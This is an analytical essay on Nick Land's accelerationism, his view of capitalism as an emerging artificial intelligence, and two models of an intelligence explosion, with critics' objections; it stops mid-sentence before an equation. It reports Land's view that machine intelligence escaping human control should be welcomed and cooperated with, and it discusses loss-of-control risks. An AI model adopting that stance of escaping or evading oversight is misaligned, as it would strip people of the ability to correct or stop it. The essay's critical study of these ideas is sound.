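# The Dark Enlightenment and the accelerationist case for an intelligence explosion

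## The people, the texts and the words

The Dark Enlightenment is a small current of political thought that formed on blogs in the early 2010s around the English philosopher Nick Land, who named it in a long 2012 essay. Land holds that capitalism is building a machine intelligence greater than any human one, and that democracy and the ideal of equality slow this down. Many people have feared that machines might escape human control. The current is unusual because Land thinks people should welcome the escape, even if humanity does not survive it, and should arrange their politics to let it happen.

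The idea of a runaway machine intelligence is older than Land's career. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, because design is an intellectual task. It could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any process in which intelligent systems build more intelligent ones, faster and faster. The expected result is a superintelligence, an artificial mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

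An intelligence explosion is a case of positive feedback. The term belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Positive feedback amplifies a change in a system, as when a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker and the whistle gets louder. Negative feedback damps a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a room that has grown too warm. "Positive" here does not mean good. Wiener generally preferred negative feedback, while much of Land's thought starts from a preference for positive feedback.

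Land's own position also differs from neoreaction and transhumanism. Neoreaction (NRx) is the anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian school of bloggers that grew from the writings of the American programmer Curtis Yarvin from 2007 on. Journalists often call the whole school the "Dark Enlightenment", but Land's version, with its hopes for machine intelligence, differs enough from the rest to need its own name. Transhumanism is the movement to improve human bodies, minds and lifespans through technology. Transhumanists expect many of the same inventions as Land, but they want them to benefit people.

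### Land at Warwick

Land, born in 1962, wrote a doctoral dissertation at Essex on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl and became a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Warwick in 1987. He published his only full-length book of those years, on the French writer Georges Bataille, in 1992.

Land began on the left. In a 1988 essay on Kant, the earliest piece in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011), he treated South African apartheid as the model of the modern nation-state, arguing that capitalism needs the labour of the poor but must also keep them at a distance. He looked to a militant feminism to break up this arrangement. But he already thought trade could dissolve nation, family and race, and he criticised capitalism for holding this power back.

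By 1992 Land's complaint had become something close to enthusiasm. He and Sadie Plant, then a lecturer in cultural studies at Birmingham, wrote an essay called "Cyberpositive" and presented it at a symposium on drug culture. The music journalist Simon Reynolds (2009) explains the title as a twist on Wiener in *Renegade Academia*, an article he had written a decade earlier from interviews with the people involved. Plant and Land favoured positive feedback, particularly the tendency of markets to create disorder and upset whatever tries to control them. They wrote, without meaning it as a criticism, that "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind".

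The idea behind this came largely from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who had suggested in the 1970s that opponents of capitalism might do better to intensify its dissolving tendencies than to resist them. Plant told Reynolds that left-wing criticism could happily carry on but "wasn't ever going to get anywhere". She and Land came to think that if capitalism was sweeping away the past, "Maybe it should sweep away faster."

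In May 1994 Land read "Meltdown" at Virtual Futures, a conference organised by graduate students at Warwick. The piece describes, in the style of cyberpunk fiction, how markets and computing fuse into a single process that leaves its human hosts behind. Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* introduces Land with the piece's best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Tony Durham (1995), in *Cyber seers*, a report for the *Times Higher*, counted 540 people at the next year's conference, nearly double the first. They had come for a mixture of French philosophy, techno and performance art. At least one was a transhumanist from a group called the Extropians, who expected life to evolve beyond humanity and spread far outside the solar system. A student organiser told Durham that the department's new tribe consisted of "Nick Land, Sadie Plant and 70 per cent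 of the graduate school".

Plant moved to Warwick that autumn as a research fellow, bringing several of her students, and the university planned a research centre around her, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU. Warwick expected something like internet studies, but the CCRU mixed Wiener's cybernetics with Deleuze and Guattari, chaos theory, science fiction and jungle, a fast style of British dance music. Its members wrote what they called theory-fiction, in which philosophers appear alongside invented characters. Some later became well known, including the cultural critic Mark Fisher and Steve Goodman, who makes music as Kode9.

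Plant resigned in March 1997, before anyone had finished the unit's paperwork, and Land took over as director for what the university had decided would be the last year. Andrew Benjamin, who ran graduate studies in philosophy, told Reynolds that officially one would have to say the CCRU "didn't ever exist", although it had an office with its name on the door about fifty metres from his own. The members were delighted and included this in their own account of their history.

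Land resigned in 1998. He had skipped a seminar where the department wanted him to explain the unit's research and gone to the CCRU's own conference in Wolverhampton instead. The more lasting problem was that the department did not regard the unit's work as philosophy and so could not count it when assessing departmental publications. Reynolds found the group above a branch of The Body Shop in Leamington Spa, absorbed in diagrams that combined the Kabbalah with H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Plant had left the group by then. She said she could not go along with the number mysticism and disliked finding herself "the sensible, conservative one".

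Around the turn of the century Land had a breakdown, after what he later called "perhaps a year of fanatical abuse" of amphetamine. He then moved to Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and wrote guidebooks, including one to the 2010 World Expo. His Warwick years have since become a much-embellished legend, which Land does not encourage. In *Land Down Under*, Cameron Hurst (2026) quotes him as saying that the "biographical stance is itself the delusion to be escaped".

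### Yarvin and the essay of 2012

While Land was in Shanghai, Curtis Yarvin was writing a blog in the United States under the name Mencius Moldbug. He began in 2007 and wrote at great length. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* calls him "the closest thing there is to a founder of neoreaction" and treats his book-length *Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives* as central to the school's canon. The influences it describes include the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle, the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises and Tolkien. Yarvin coined much of the vocabulary that other neoreactionaries use. He thinks democracy has failed beyond repair and would hand the state to something like a chief executive. His case against democracy did not start from artificial intelligence and does not depend on it.

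Land's essay "The Dark Enlightenment" comments on Yarvin's ideas and develops them. Hurst lists some of its proposals: constitutional republicanism in place of representative democracy, the "massive downsizing" of government, and hard money in place of central banking. Much of this would be familiar to any American libertarian, though the essay's attack on human equality, which it treats as a superstition, would be less so. The link between this programme and a coming machine intelligence comes mostly from related writing, above all Land's blog Xenosystems, which he started in 2013. There he wrote about both neoreaction and runaway technology, and often argued that they were the same subject.

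He and Yarvin did not meet until February 2026, at a house party in San Francisco.

### How accelerationism got its name

Land is often called the father of accelerationism, but it was named by an opponent, Benjamin Noys, a British critic of contemporary theory, in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). The word had appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, but Noys made it the label for a position. His main targets were French books of the 1970s by Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. According to the philosopher Vincent Lê's *Aeon* essay *The no-human future* (2026), Noys used the word for a wish "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better", and explicitly connected it with Land only in his next book on the subject, *Malign Velocities* (2014).

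People whom Noys meant to criticise then adopted the word. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published an accelerationist manifesto in 2013. They wanted to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, automate as much work as possible, and use the result to move beyond capitalism. They wanted to learn from Land and then correct him. Writing in e-flux, Alex Williams (2013) objected that capitalism was no longer delivering the shocks Land had promised, that technology had become a way of flattering the individual consumer, and that "capital alone will not deliver" a radically new society. This fairly described much of the consumer technology of 2013, but it has proved less accurate about what private investment could do for machine intelligence, which was Land's subject.

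Land himself eventually accepted the name. By 2017 he had written *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which opens by warning that anyone trying to decide what they think about accelerationism had better do so quickly. In his use, accelerationism is the claim that technocapital, his term for markets and technology taken as one process, reinforces itself and that people cannot steer it. The left accelerationists, by contrast, thought the purpose of accelerationism was to steer that process.

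A different use of "accelerationism" took hold in Silicon Valley. In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen took up the theme in a manifesto the following year. He borrowed Land's word "techno-capital", but wrote that the "techno-capital machine" "works for us", which Land would not say. The e/acc writers share Land's enthusiasm for unregulated technology and his dislike of anyone who wants to slow it down, but they mostly leave out his view of what becomes of human beings.

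Some neo-Nazis also call themselves accelerationists, meaning that they hope terrorist attacks will bring on a race war. That use of the word is outside the subject of this report.

Lê thinks that most later versions of accelerationism misunderstand Land badly. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) concedes that there have been misunderstandings but traces them to "the ambiguities and tensions of accelerationism itself". He also observes that the left version has faded while the right-wing ones persist. Both Lê and Noys seem to be describing something real. The vocabulary of e/acc shows Land's influence, but Andreessen and "Meltdown" differ on the most important question, which is whether the machines are meant to serve humans.

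### The texts and how to read them

Land's writings from the 1990s are hard to check because they appeared in small journals, exhibition catalogues and privately printed magazines, or were only read aloud. *Fanged Noumena*, edited by Robin Mackay (now Maya B. Kronic) and Ray Brassier, collected most of them in 2011. Its first printing was a thousand copies, and according to Hurst it is now in its thirteenth edition. A separate volume collects the texts that the CCRU signed as a group. Accounts date "Meltdown" variously to 1994, 1995 or 1997. According to the source list in *Fanged Noumena*, Land delivered it in May 1994 and the CCRU's own journal printed it in 1997, which explains two of the three dates.

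The later writings are less well preserved. Xenosystems disappeared from the web in 2022. Archived copies of many posts survive, as do copies on other people's sites, some of them reworded. Passage Press published a book edition in 2024, but it is a selection arranged by theme, so readers cannot easily follow an argument from one week to the next or see whom Land was answering. An archived copy of the original post is the best evidence for the wording of a disputed sentence.

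The harder problem is knowing when Land is asserting something. Stephen Overy's doctoral thesis, *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy* (2015), sorts the Warwick writings into three projects. Land first criticised earlier philosophers, in more or less recognisable academic prose. He then reworked Deleuze and Guattari into a theory of desire as an impersonal, machine-like force. Finally, he experimented with codes, numbers and fiction, in pieces where, Overy says, nothing resembles a traditionally structured argument. Overy puts "Meltdown" among these experiments, which is awkward because people quote it more often than any other text for Land's view of artificial intelligence. By Overy's account, Land had by then stopped judging such pieces by their logic and was judging them by their power to predict.

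In Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), a former doctoral student recalls that Land "preferred his comments to be as outlandish as possible" and once told a puzzled older colleague that human experience deserved about as much study as the experience of sea slugs. The CCRU attributed some of its theories to an invented Professor Barker. When Reynolds called Barker an imaginary mentor, Land answered, with a glint in his eye, that the group would be a bit reluctant to say "imaginary" now.

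Land denies that the stranger claims are figures of speech. The CCRU wrote about beings called Lemurs that haunt the minds of the living. When Monica Sobchak suggested in *In conversation with Nick Land* (2025) that these must be allegorical, he replied, "They're not metaphors." He added that "Time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. The cultural critic Judith Williamson had met the same denial in the 1990s. She complained to Reynolds that the group applied the science of physical systems to society as a metaphor while denying that it was one. Goodman answered that the same processes really do occur at every scale, from geology to culture. To support that claim, the group needed evidence that markets behave like those physical systems, not just a vivid description.

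Much of what Land has written since 2012 is ordinary argumentative prose, and he has repeated certain claims in it, and in interviews, over many years. One is that a process beyond human control is under way and that the sensible response is, as he told Sobchak, "cooperating with it rather than resisting it". It is reasonable to hold him to claims like that one, and to be more cautious with a line that occurs once, in a performance, between two passages of code. Some philosophers have concluded that there is nothing in his work to argue with. Reza Negarestani, who once helped to compile *Fanged Noumena*, writes in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that such thinking "immunizes itself against reasons". That is a fair complaint about some of the work, but it doesn't justify ignoring all of it.

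Scholarship on this subject is recent. In 2015 Overy wrote that no systematic treatment of Land's work existed. According to Hurst, the first book-length study is Lê's *Unknown Lands* (2025), from a small Melbourne publisher. It came out during a burst of press interest in Land, but Lê had written most of it in 2017 and 2018, before the boom in AI chatbots. In his *Aeon* essay, Lê argues that Land has always had one aim, to attack human narcissism, the habit of supposing that reality revolves around us. On this reading, Land thought around 1988 that revolution against capitalism was the best way to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism was a better one, because it might produce an intelligence that would humble ours.

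Brassier, who knows the early work well, sees a break instead. He told the *Guardian* in 2017 that Land had gone from arguing that politics was dead to "this completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff". Lê's account explains the turn from revolution to technology well, and Land's faith in trade in the 1988 essay supports it. It does less to explain why a writer who once wanted global commerce to dissolve nations and races now posts so much about immigration and crime statistics.

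## Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land's central claim is that capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, at an early stage of its growth. He argues that markets and industry already process information, solve problems and improve their own equipment, and that any thinking machines companies build will be a later stage of the same process. He made this case in the 1990s in "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown", and returned to it in "Teleoplexy" (2014) and his 2017 introduction to accelerationism. His argument changed very little over those years, though his vocabulary changed a good deal.

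### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

The argument begins with Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They thought that every society directs what people want and do through fixed rules about things like marriage, rank and work. They called fixing these rules territorialization and loosening them deterritorialization. Older societies mostly feared the loosening, but capitalism depends on it because it needs workers who can take any job and goods that can be sold to any buyer. For example, a serf was tied to one lord and one piece of land, whereas a wage worker can go wherever someone will pay for their labor.

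Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, explains that Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism could organise production only with the help of the family and the state, so it kept restoring some fixed social forms while it dissolved others. They thought it moved towards complete dissolution but never reached it, and that reaching it would mean collapse and death. *Anti-Oedipus* states that wherever desires break loose, "global or local reterritorializations" come with them, and this passage is central to the case against Land in Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020). Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, gives the example of the Thatcher and Reagan governments, which deregulated markets while promoting pseudo-Victorian family and religious values.

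Land dropped the limit and, according to Lê, thinks capitalism is really bringing about complete dissolution, which he wants even though it would destroy us. Deleuze and Guattari had suggested going further with the market in the form of a question, and Land took it as an instruction. In his 2017 essay, Land writes that creative destruction is "the whole of" capitalism, apart from whatever delays it or partly compensates for it.

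Land does not deny that families, churches and welfare states survive, but he thinks they slow capitalism down. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism needed them to function. If they are right, removing these institutions would not accelerate it. Land offers little argument on this point. Capitalism has outlived many institutions that once looked essential to it, but it has never run without a state to enforce contracts or households to raise workers.

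### How tools come to set the ends

Land then restates the idea in Wiener's terms, with territorialization as negative feedback and deterritorialization as positive feedback. In the 2017 essay, he describes a circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". A weaver who sells more cloth can buy a better loom, make cloth more cheaply, and so sell even more. In "Meltdown", Land dates the circuit's start to the Renaissance, when new methods of calculation and ocean navigation combined with the spread of trade.

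In "Teleoplexy", Land adds a concept from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who called production "roundabout" when people put off consuming to make better tools. A fisherman who spends a week making a net eats less that week and catches more fish afterwards. Böhm-Bawerk saw such tools as a means to later consumption. Land considers what happens when this detour keeps getting longer for centuries, and more and more of the work consists of making tools that make other tools.

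Land answers that the means become the ends. For example, people build a factory to supply a town with goods. The factory has to run day and night to repay what it cost, so the town changes its working hours, its roads and eventually its schools to suit the factory. Socialists, conservatives and religious writers have long made this complaint about modern life, which Land calls the "Perennial Critique". He accepts its description of capitalism almost word for word, including the idea that the tool now controls its makers, but he does not share the critics' regret.

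Land defended the means-ends reversal in "Monkey Business", a post on Xenosystems. According to Negarestani, Land thinks anyone who deplores the reversal is advocating stupidity. His reasoning seems to be that an intelligence that must always serve human appetites will never become very intelligent. He also pursued this idea under the name "will-to-think".

"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for the result. It combines *telos*, Greek for an end or purpose, with the sense of folding in "complex". A process is teleoplexic to the extent that its means have become its purposes, so that its main product is a greater capacity to produce. Biologists similarly say that the heart is for pumping blood, although nobody designed it, because hearts that pumped well survived. Land claims that capitalism has a purpose of roughly this kind. An essay published by Historical Materialism, a Marxist journal, calls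 it "purposiveness without final purpose". In this sense, one can say that capital pursues its own growth without supposing that it has a mind.

Land goes further and says that teleoplexy is "indistinguishable from intelligence". He thinks of it as a quantity, like temperature, that a process can have more or less of, but he has no way to measure it. Prices are the obvious candidate, since markets reward whatever is more productive, but he gives three reasons why they are hard to use. Prices show only relative value, they include guesses about the future, and the people who estimate what the economy is worth change its value when they trade on their estimates. He writes that accelerationism "has eventually to measure it (or disintegrate trying)", but twelve years later no one has measured it.

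The reasoning also has a gap, because people can need a tool for everything they want without wanting the tool itself. Land has argued as though needing it meant wanting it. Negarestani quotes his claim that if whatever we want "leads through Pythia", Land's name for an oracle-like machine intelligence, "then what we really want is Pythia". Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but this does not mean that he really wants oxygen. The reply seems decisive against an argument about what people want. Land could make a better argument, that what people want hardly matters if those who neglect their tools lose to those who do not.

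### The invasion from the future

In *Machinic Desire*, Land writes that what looks to humanity like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ..." that must assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. According to the abstract of the Italian article *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, Land's theory of time rests on the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. Read literally, this means that a future superintelligence is bringing about its own creation, helped by people who thought they were building banks or computers for their own reasons.

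The same essay also draws a more useful comparison from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves and evolve were crystals in clay. In his account, carbon molecules began as parts of the crystals' copying machinery, gradually did more of the copying, and eventually copied themselves without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Land quotes, thought machines might now replace organic life in the same way, with human beings in the position of the clay.

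The comparison requires no time travel. Nothing in the clay was preparing for DNA, and if the chemistry had gone a little differently, DNA would not have taken over. The crystals seem to have prepared the way, and the takeover looks like an invasion, because we are telling the story backwards from DNA.

"Teleoplexy" needs no strange physics to explain how the future acts on the present. Investors pay for a power station or a data centre because of what they expect it to earn in ten years. Land points out that values that so far exist only as estimates acquire "a power of command" over what people do now. This distinguishes capitalism from an economy that mostly repeats last year's harvest. Forecasts can even help bring about what they predict, which is part of what Land means by hyperstition.

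False forecasts attract investment just as well as true ones. During the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors put fortunes into lines that nobody built. If only the expected future acts on the present, a reader who takes the time-travel language as metaphor can still accept the feedback loop, the forecasts and the possibility of a takeover, but has no assurance that the takeover will happen. Land has said that the time-travelling machines are not metaphors. Yet in "Teleoplexy" he allows that large institutions might divert the process, and that someone might abort it in the name of a "friendly AI". It is hard to see how anyone could abort an intelligence that was already acting from the future.

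### Where an agent comes in

To try the theory on a small case, suppose a trading firm has $100 million and makes a profit of 10 per cent in its first year. The owners keep half of the profit and spend the other half, $5 million, on better trading software. Every $5 million spent on software raises the rate of profit by one percentage point. In the second year the firm makes $11 million and spends $5.5 million on software, and in the third it makes $12.1 million. The rate of profit doubles in a little over seven years. This is positive feedback, and so far the owners' wish for more money explains all of it.

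If competitors also reinvest their profits, owners who take the whole profit as income find after a few years that their software is the worst in the market, and they go out of business. An observer can therefore predict that any surviving firm will reinvest heavily, without knowing whether its owners are greedy, bored or running the fund for a hospital. This is the strongest part of Land's case. In *Machinic Desire* he calls greed an obsolete category and asks what could be more impersonal than a financier "striving to double $10 billion". A person with $10 billion has no personal use for another $10 billion, so competition explains the behaviour better than personal appetite does.

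Positing an agent still adds nothing to the explanation at this stage. Selection among firms explains the pattern, just as selection among finches explains their beaks without a mind designing them.

Suppose instead that the owners let the software choose its own upgrades. It has a model of its market, compares possible improvements, orders the data and computing time it needs, and finds a substitute when a manager cancels a subscription. Calling it an agent is now useful because it lets the manager predict that the software will look for another route if one is blocked. But the agent here is the firm's software. To show that capital as a whole is an agent, Land would need to show that the whole market gets around obstacles in a way that the traders' separate aims do not already explain.

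Markets get round many obstacles. When a government taxes one kind of trade, money often moves to another, but each trader's wish to avoid the tax is enough to explain this. Financial crashes are evidence against capitalism being a single agent, because every firm sells to protect itself and the selling destroys the capital they were all trying to protect. Land could reply that crashes clear away weak firms and leave the process stronger. Sometimes they do, but forest fires have a similar effect on forests, and a forest is not a single agent.

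Capital can be called intelligent in a more modest sense, because prices combine knowledge that no single person has. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Land builds on this when he calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system and compares removing them to removing a worker's cortex. The record of central planning in the twentieth century gives him some support.

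A price system, however, works out how to satisfy the people who can pay. Its aims come from them, weighted by how much money they have, and the wants of someone with no money have no effect. For capital to have aims of its own, a large part of the spending would have to come from something other than people. In "Teleoplexy" Land treats this as a future development. He asks what it would take for the process to "attain self-awareness", and answers that the price system would have to start finding prices that direct money into automation, self-improving machines and finally an intelligence explosion. He adds that research might confirm or disconfirm this expectation. On this reading, the 1993 claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence has become a claim that it may be turning into one, which is much easier to defend.

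### Stagnation

Like Land, several of his critics value technology, but they object that capitalism does not deliver it. The best known is Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU. His essay *Terminator vs Avatar*, included in the 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*, argues that Land had lost Deleuze and Guattari's most important insight, that capitalism restores old forms as fast as it destroys them. Land had expected capital to shed its human face, but it produced nostalgia, pastiche, and computers with friendly advertisements. Fisher concluded that capital could not do without the human face.

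Williams complained about trivial consumer technology and also distinguished speed from acceleration. An economy may move very fast without going anywhere new if its basic rule, accumulation for its own sake, never changes. In *A Marxist Heresy*, Cunningham quotes the complaint in Williams and Srnicek's manifesto that "the future has been cancelled".

The manifesto's plan depended on separating technological acceleration from capitalism. In the 2017 essay, Land replies directly that this distinction is "wholly artificial", and that anything that can consistently speed up social change "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He would probably blame stagnation on regulation, since "Teleoplexy" describes the governance of modern societies as an attempt at a "controlled explosion".

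The reply to the manifesto wins the argument by defining capital as whatever accelerates. By that definition, a government laboratory that accelerates things is also capital, so Land's theory no longer favours private enterprise over public spending. Such cases appear in Land's own work. In the pages just before "Meltdown" in *Fanged Noumena*, he remarks that virtual reality had medical and military uses before it reached the entertainment market, and "Meltdown" itself describes deregulation and the state driving each other into cyberspace. Under a narrower definition that covers only private enterprise, a successful public programme would count as evidence against him.

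The growth of AI since 2013 has helped Land's side of this argument, but his timetable has held up badly. "Meltdown" lists accelerating dates that begin with 1500, 1756, 1884 and 1948 and end with 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each interval is half the one before it, from 256 years down to one, so the series approaches 2012 without ever passing it. It would be unfair to hold theory-fiction to the exact year, but nothing resembling a meltdown happened in 2012, and the same piece contains the line about nothing human getting out of the near future. Fisher's point about culture also stands. AI companies sell many of their systems as helpful companions with pleasant voices, which looks more like giving the technology a human face than removing one.

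Williams also reports a technical objection from Negarestani, who drew on the philosopher of science Giuseppe Longo. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, while natural processes are continuous, and in some of them a tiny initial error grows into a huge one. Computation therefore cannot track reality accurately. This explains why long-range weather forecasts fail, but it is a weak argument against superintelligence, because a machine only has to outperform human brains, which cannot predict the weather a year ahead either.

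### Whether capital can do without people

In a talk at Goldsmiths in 2010, the philosopher Ray Brassier accused Land of humanising capital. The charge is clever because Land's lifelong aim has been to get away from the human point of view, and Lê reports it at length and endorses it. Brassier argued that global capitalism, however impersonal it looks, depends on the ordinary psychology of brokers, managers, workers and shoppers, whom he called its "indispensable support system". If they stopped wanting money and things, capitalism would stop. A philosopher who sides with capital against humanity therefore ends up siding with some particular, fairly self-centred humans.

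Brassier's second objection concerned knowledge. Land holds that human thought distorts reality and cannot represent it properly, yet he describes in some detail what reality is like and where it is heading. Lê explains that Land deals with this by turning from theory to practice, because people can speed up the real even if they cannot know it. But they still need a reason to think that capitalism, rather than something else, is the thing to speed up.

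Land had answered Brassier's complaint about psychology before Brassier made it. In "Meltdown" he writes that capital keeps human characteristics only "as a symptom of underdevelopment", and in "Machinic Desire" he predicts that even the billionaires will give way to automatic trading systems that people own in name only. Brassier describes present-day capitalism, which still needs people, but Land expects that need to end.

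This is a fair answer, but it turns a claim about the nature of capital into a forecast. For the forecast to come true, machines would have to replace people as investors and customers as well as workers, and replacing workers is the easiest of these to imagine. The idea has admirers. A discussion in e-flux of the book *Exocapitalism* describes capital as "increasingly indifferent to the problems of reproducing organic life" and as favouring software because it needs so little labour. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian journal article, is less enthusiastic. It finds that Land traces real tendencies in capitalism persuasively, but that his contradictions give good grounds to doubt that capital is breaking away from human subjectivity.

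Ownership is a further difficulty. Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, notices that the machine intelligence in "Meltdown" starts out as somebody's property, so capital confines the intelligence it creates. Wark adds that Land never follows this up. Land did return to property in "Teleoplexy", where he calls ownership a "profoundly defective" concept and predicts that the law will fail to recognise the new agents when they appear. He may be right, but people can enforce a defective concept for a very long time. As long as the owners of an intelligent machine can sell it, switch it off or take a rival to court over it, technocapital has not escaped its owners. A few people would then own an exceptionally powerful machine, and that would call for a political argument quite different from Land's.

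### Prices and reasons

Negarestani's objection is the deepest because he accepts so much of Land's case against humanism. He first made it in "The Labor of the Inhuman", which appeared in the same 2014 anthology as "Teleoplexy", and he renewed it in December 2025. He agrees that human beings as they are now have no sacred status, and he uses "the inhuman" to mean their ability to revise themselves. In his view, being rational means making commitments, accepting what follows from them, and changing them when somebody shows that they are wrong. This doesn't depend on biology, so a machine that could do it would have the same standing as a person, and Negarestani says it would be wrong to treat that machine as a tool.

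Capital does not qualify as an intelligence, because it has no way of being wrong. Negarestani writes, "Price is a signal, not a reason." A price records what happened among people with certain amounts of money and power, but it does not justify the result. Suppose two trading programs each make $10 million in a year, one because it learned to predict harvests and the other because it found a fault in the exchange's computers. Their profits are identical, so we need a standard other than profit to say that the first understood something and the second did not.

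He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. A trait may be common among the winners of a competition without being the reason they won. Successful firms may have clever software and expensive offices even if the market is selecting for something else, such as size or political connections. Land's argument requires the market to select for intelligence in particular, over a long period, and he mostly assumes that it does. That assumption is reasonable for the trading firm, but much less so for a company that depends on public contracts or an old monopoly.

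Land's reply is already in "Teleoplexy". He says that the interests of stability are established first and so are voiced first, which means that critics condemned accelerationism before anyone had stated it. On this view, the critics speak for the mechanism that keeps the system stable. Lê defended Land against Negarestani along related lines in 2019. As Negarestani describes the defence, Lê regards the demand for shared reasons as another form of human vanity, and thinks that superior intelligences will correct our ideas better than discussion can, so that "only time will tell". Negarestani has two good answers. He says that anyone who argues this way is offering a reason, and so has not escaped from reasons. He adds that a theory which treats every objection as a symptom never has to answer one.

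They do not show that Land's forecast is false. "Intelligence" can mean the ability to give and accept reasons, or the ability to get things done in many circumstances, and a machine could have much of the second and little of the first. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a later text published by Triple Ampersand, concedes this about present-day AI, in which "operational agency can intensify" without the rational unity that Negarestani's account of mind required. Such a system might well outcompete human beings, but Land cannot call this an improvement and expect agreement. In "Teleoplexy" he describes the direction of the process as "absolute but obscure improvement", and if the improvement is obscure to everyone, including him, he cannot tell it apart from mere growth.

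## Two ideas of an intelligence explosion

Good coined the term "intelligence explosion", and Land uses it for the last stage of technocapital's growth. Good imagined a machine that designs better machines, while Land describes the whole technical economy improving itself, in a process that isn't centered on any single machine.

### Good's argument

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since those activities include designing machines, Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord spells out a step Good left implicit, that each new machine is also better than the last at building machines.

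Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's argument shows that machines could take over the work of improving machines, but whether this produces an explosion depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

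Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Land's version

Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. This made coal cheaper, which made iron cheaper, which made engines cheaper, and some of those engines pulled coal trains. The improvement came from the whole arrangement of mines, foundries, inventors and lenders, not from engines designing other engines. Land has this kind of loop in mind. He dates its start to the Renaissance, so for him the explosion is already centuries old and AI companies are a late part of it.

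Today's researchers mostly study Good's version. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better software for designing chips. They think AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do itself.

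Either explosion could happen without the other. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. That would be an explosion in Good's sense with little change to the economy. The reverse happened in the Industrial Revolution, when the economy sped up greatly although no machine could design anything.

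The two ideas also call for different evidence. To test for Good's explosion, one would check how much of the research at AI laboratories is done by machines and whether improvements are arriving faster. To test for Land's, one would check how fast the productive capacity of the whole economy is growing, whether that growth rate is rising, and how much of the economy's income goes into automation instead of consumption.

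Economic history offers some support for an explosion on Land's scale. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. But the growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. This feedback loop depended on greater wealth leading to more people, and people who became rich began to have fewer children.

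On present evidence, population growth will not supply the acceleration Land expects. If machines could do the thinking, wealth could again produce more minds, because a company can buy more computers. Land's forecast therefore depends on something like Good's explosion happening inside the larger one, although the economy has run for centuries without it.

### Catastrophe

Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as one of the risks of an intelligence explosion. People might lose the ability to check what the machines are doing, and a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, might corrupt the systems it builds. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues propose measures including independent auditors and limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Their definition of an explosion also covers one that stays under human control, which they would much prefer.

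For Land, loss of control is part of what "explosion" means, because a process that waited for a committee's decision would still be regulated. "Meltdown" opens with markets learning to manufacture intelligence while politics "tries to get a grip". In "Teleoplexy" the process ends in an "escape into intelligence explosion". In the 2017 essay he considers the complaint that events move too fast for institutions to respond, and answers that being rushed to the point of "terminal institutional paralysis" is the phenomenon itself.

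Land's explosion is catastrophic in the sense of the original Greek word, which means an overturning, because whatever had been in charge no longer is. The definition doesn't imply that everyone dies. Land thinks humanity may well not survive, but that is a separate prediction that needs its own argument.

Under this definition, evidence that AI is speeding up is not yet evidence for Land's explosion, because a very fast process may still have an owner who can stop it. Land needs to show both that the process runs away and that nobody can stop it.

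### The mathematics

A simple equation separates growth that explodes from growth that does not. Let *A* stand for capability, on some scale, and suppose that capability helps to produce more of itself:
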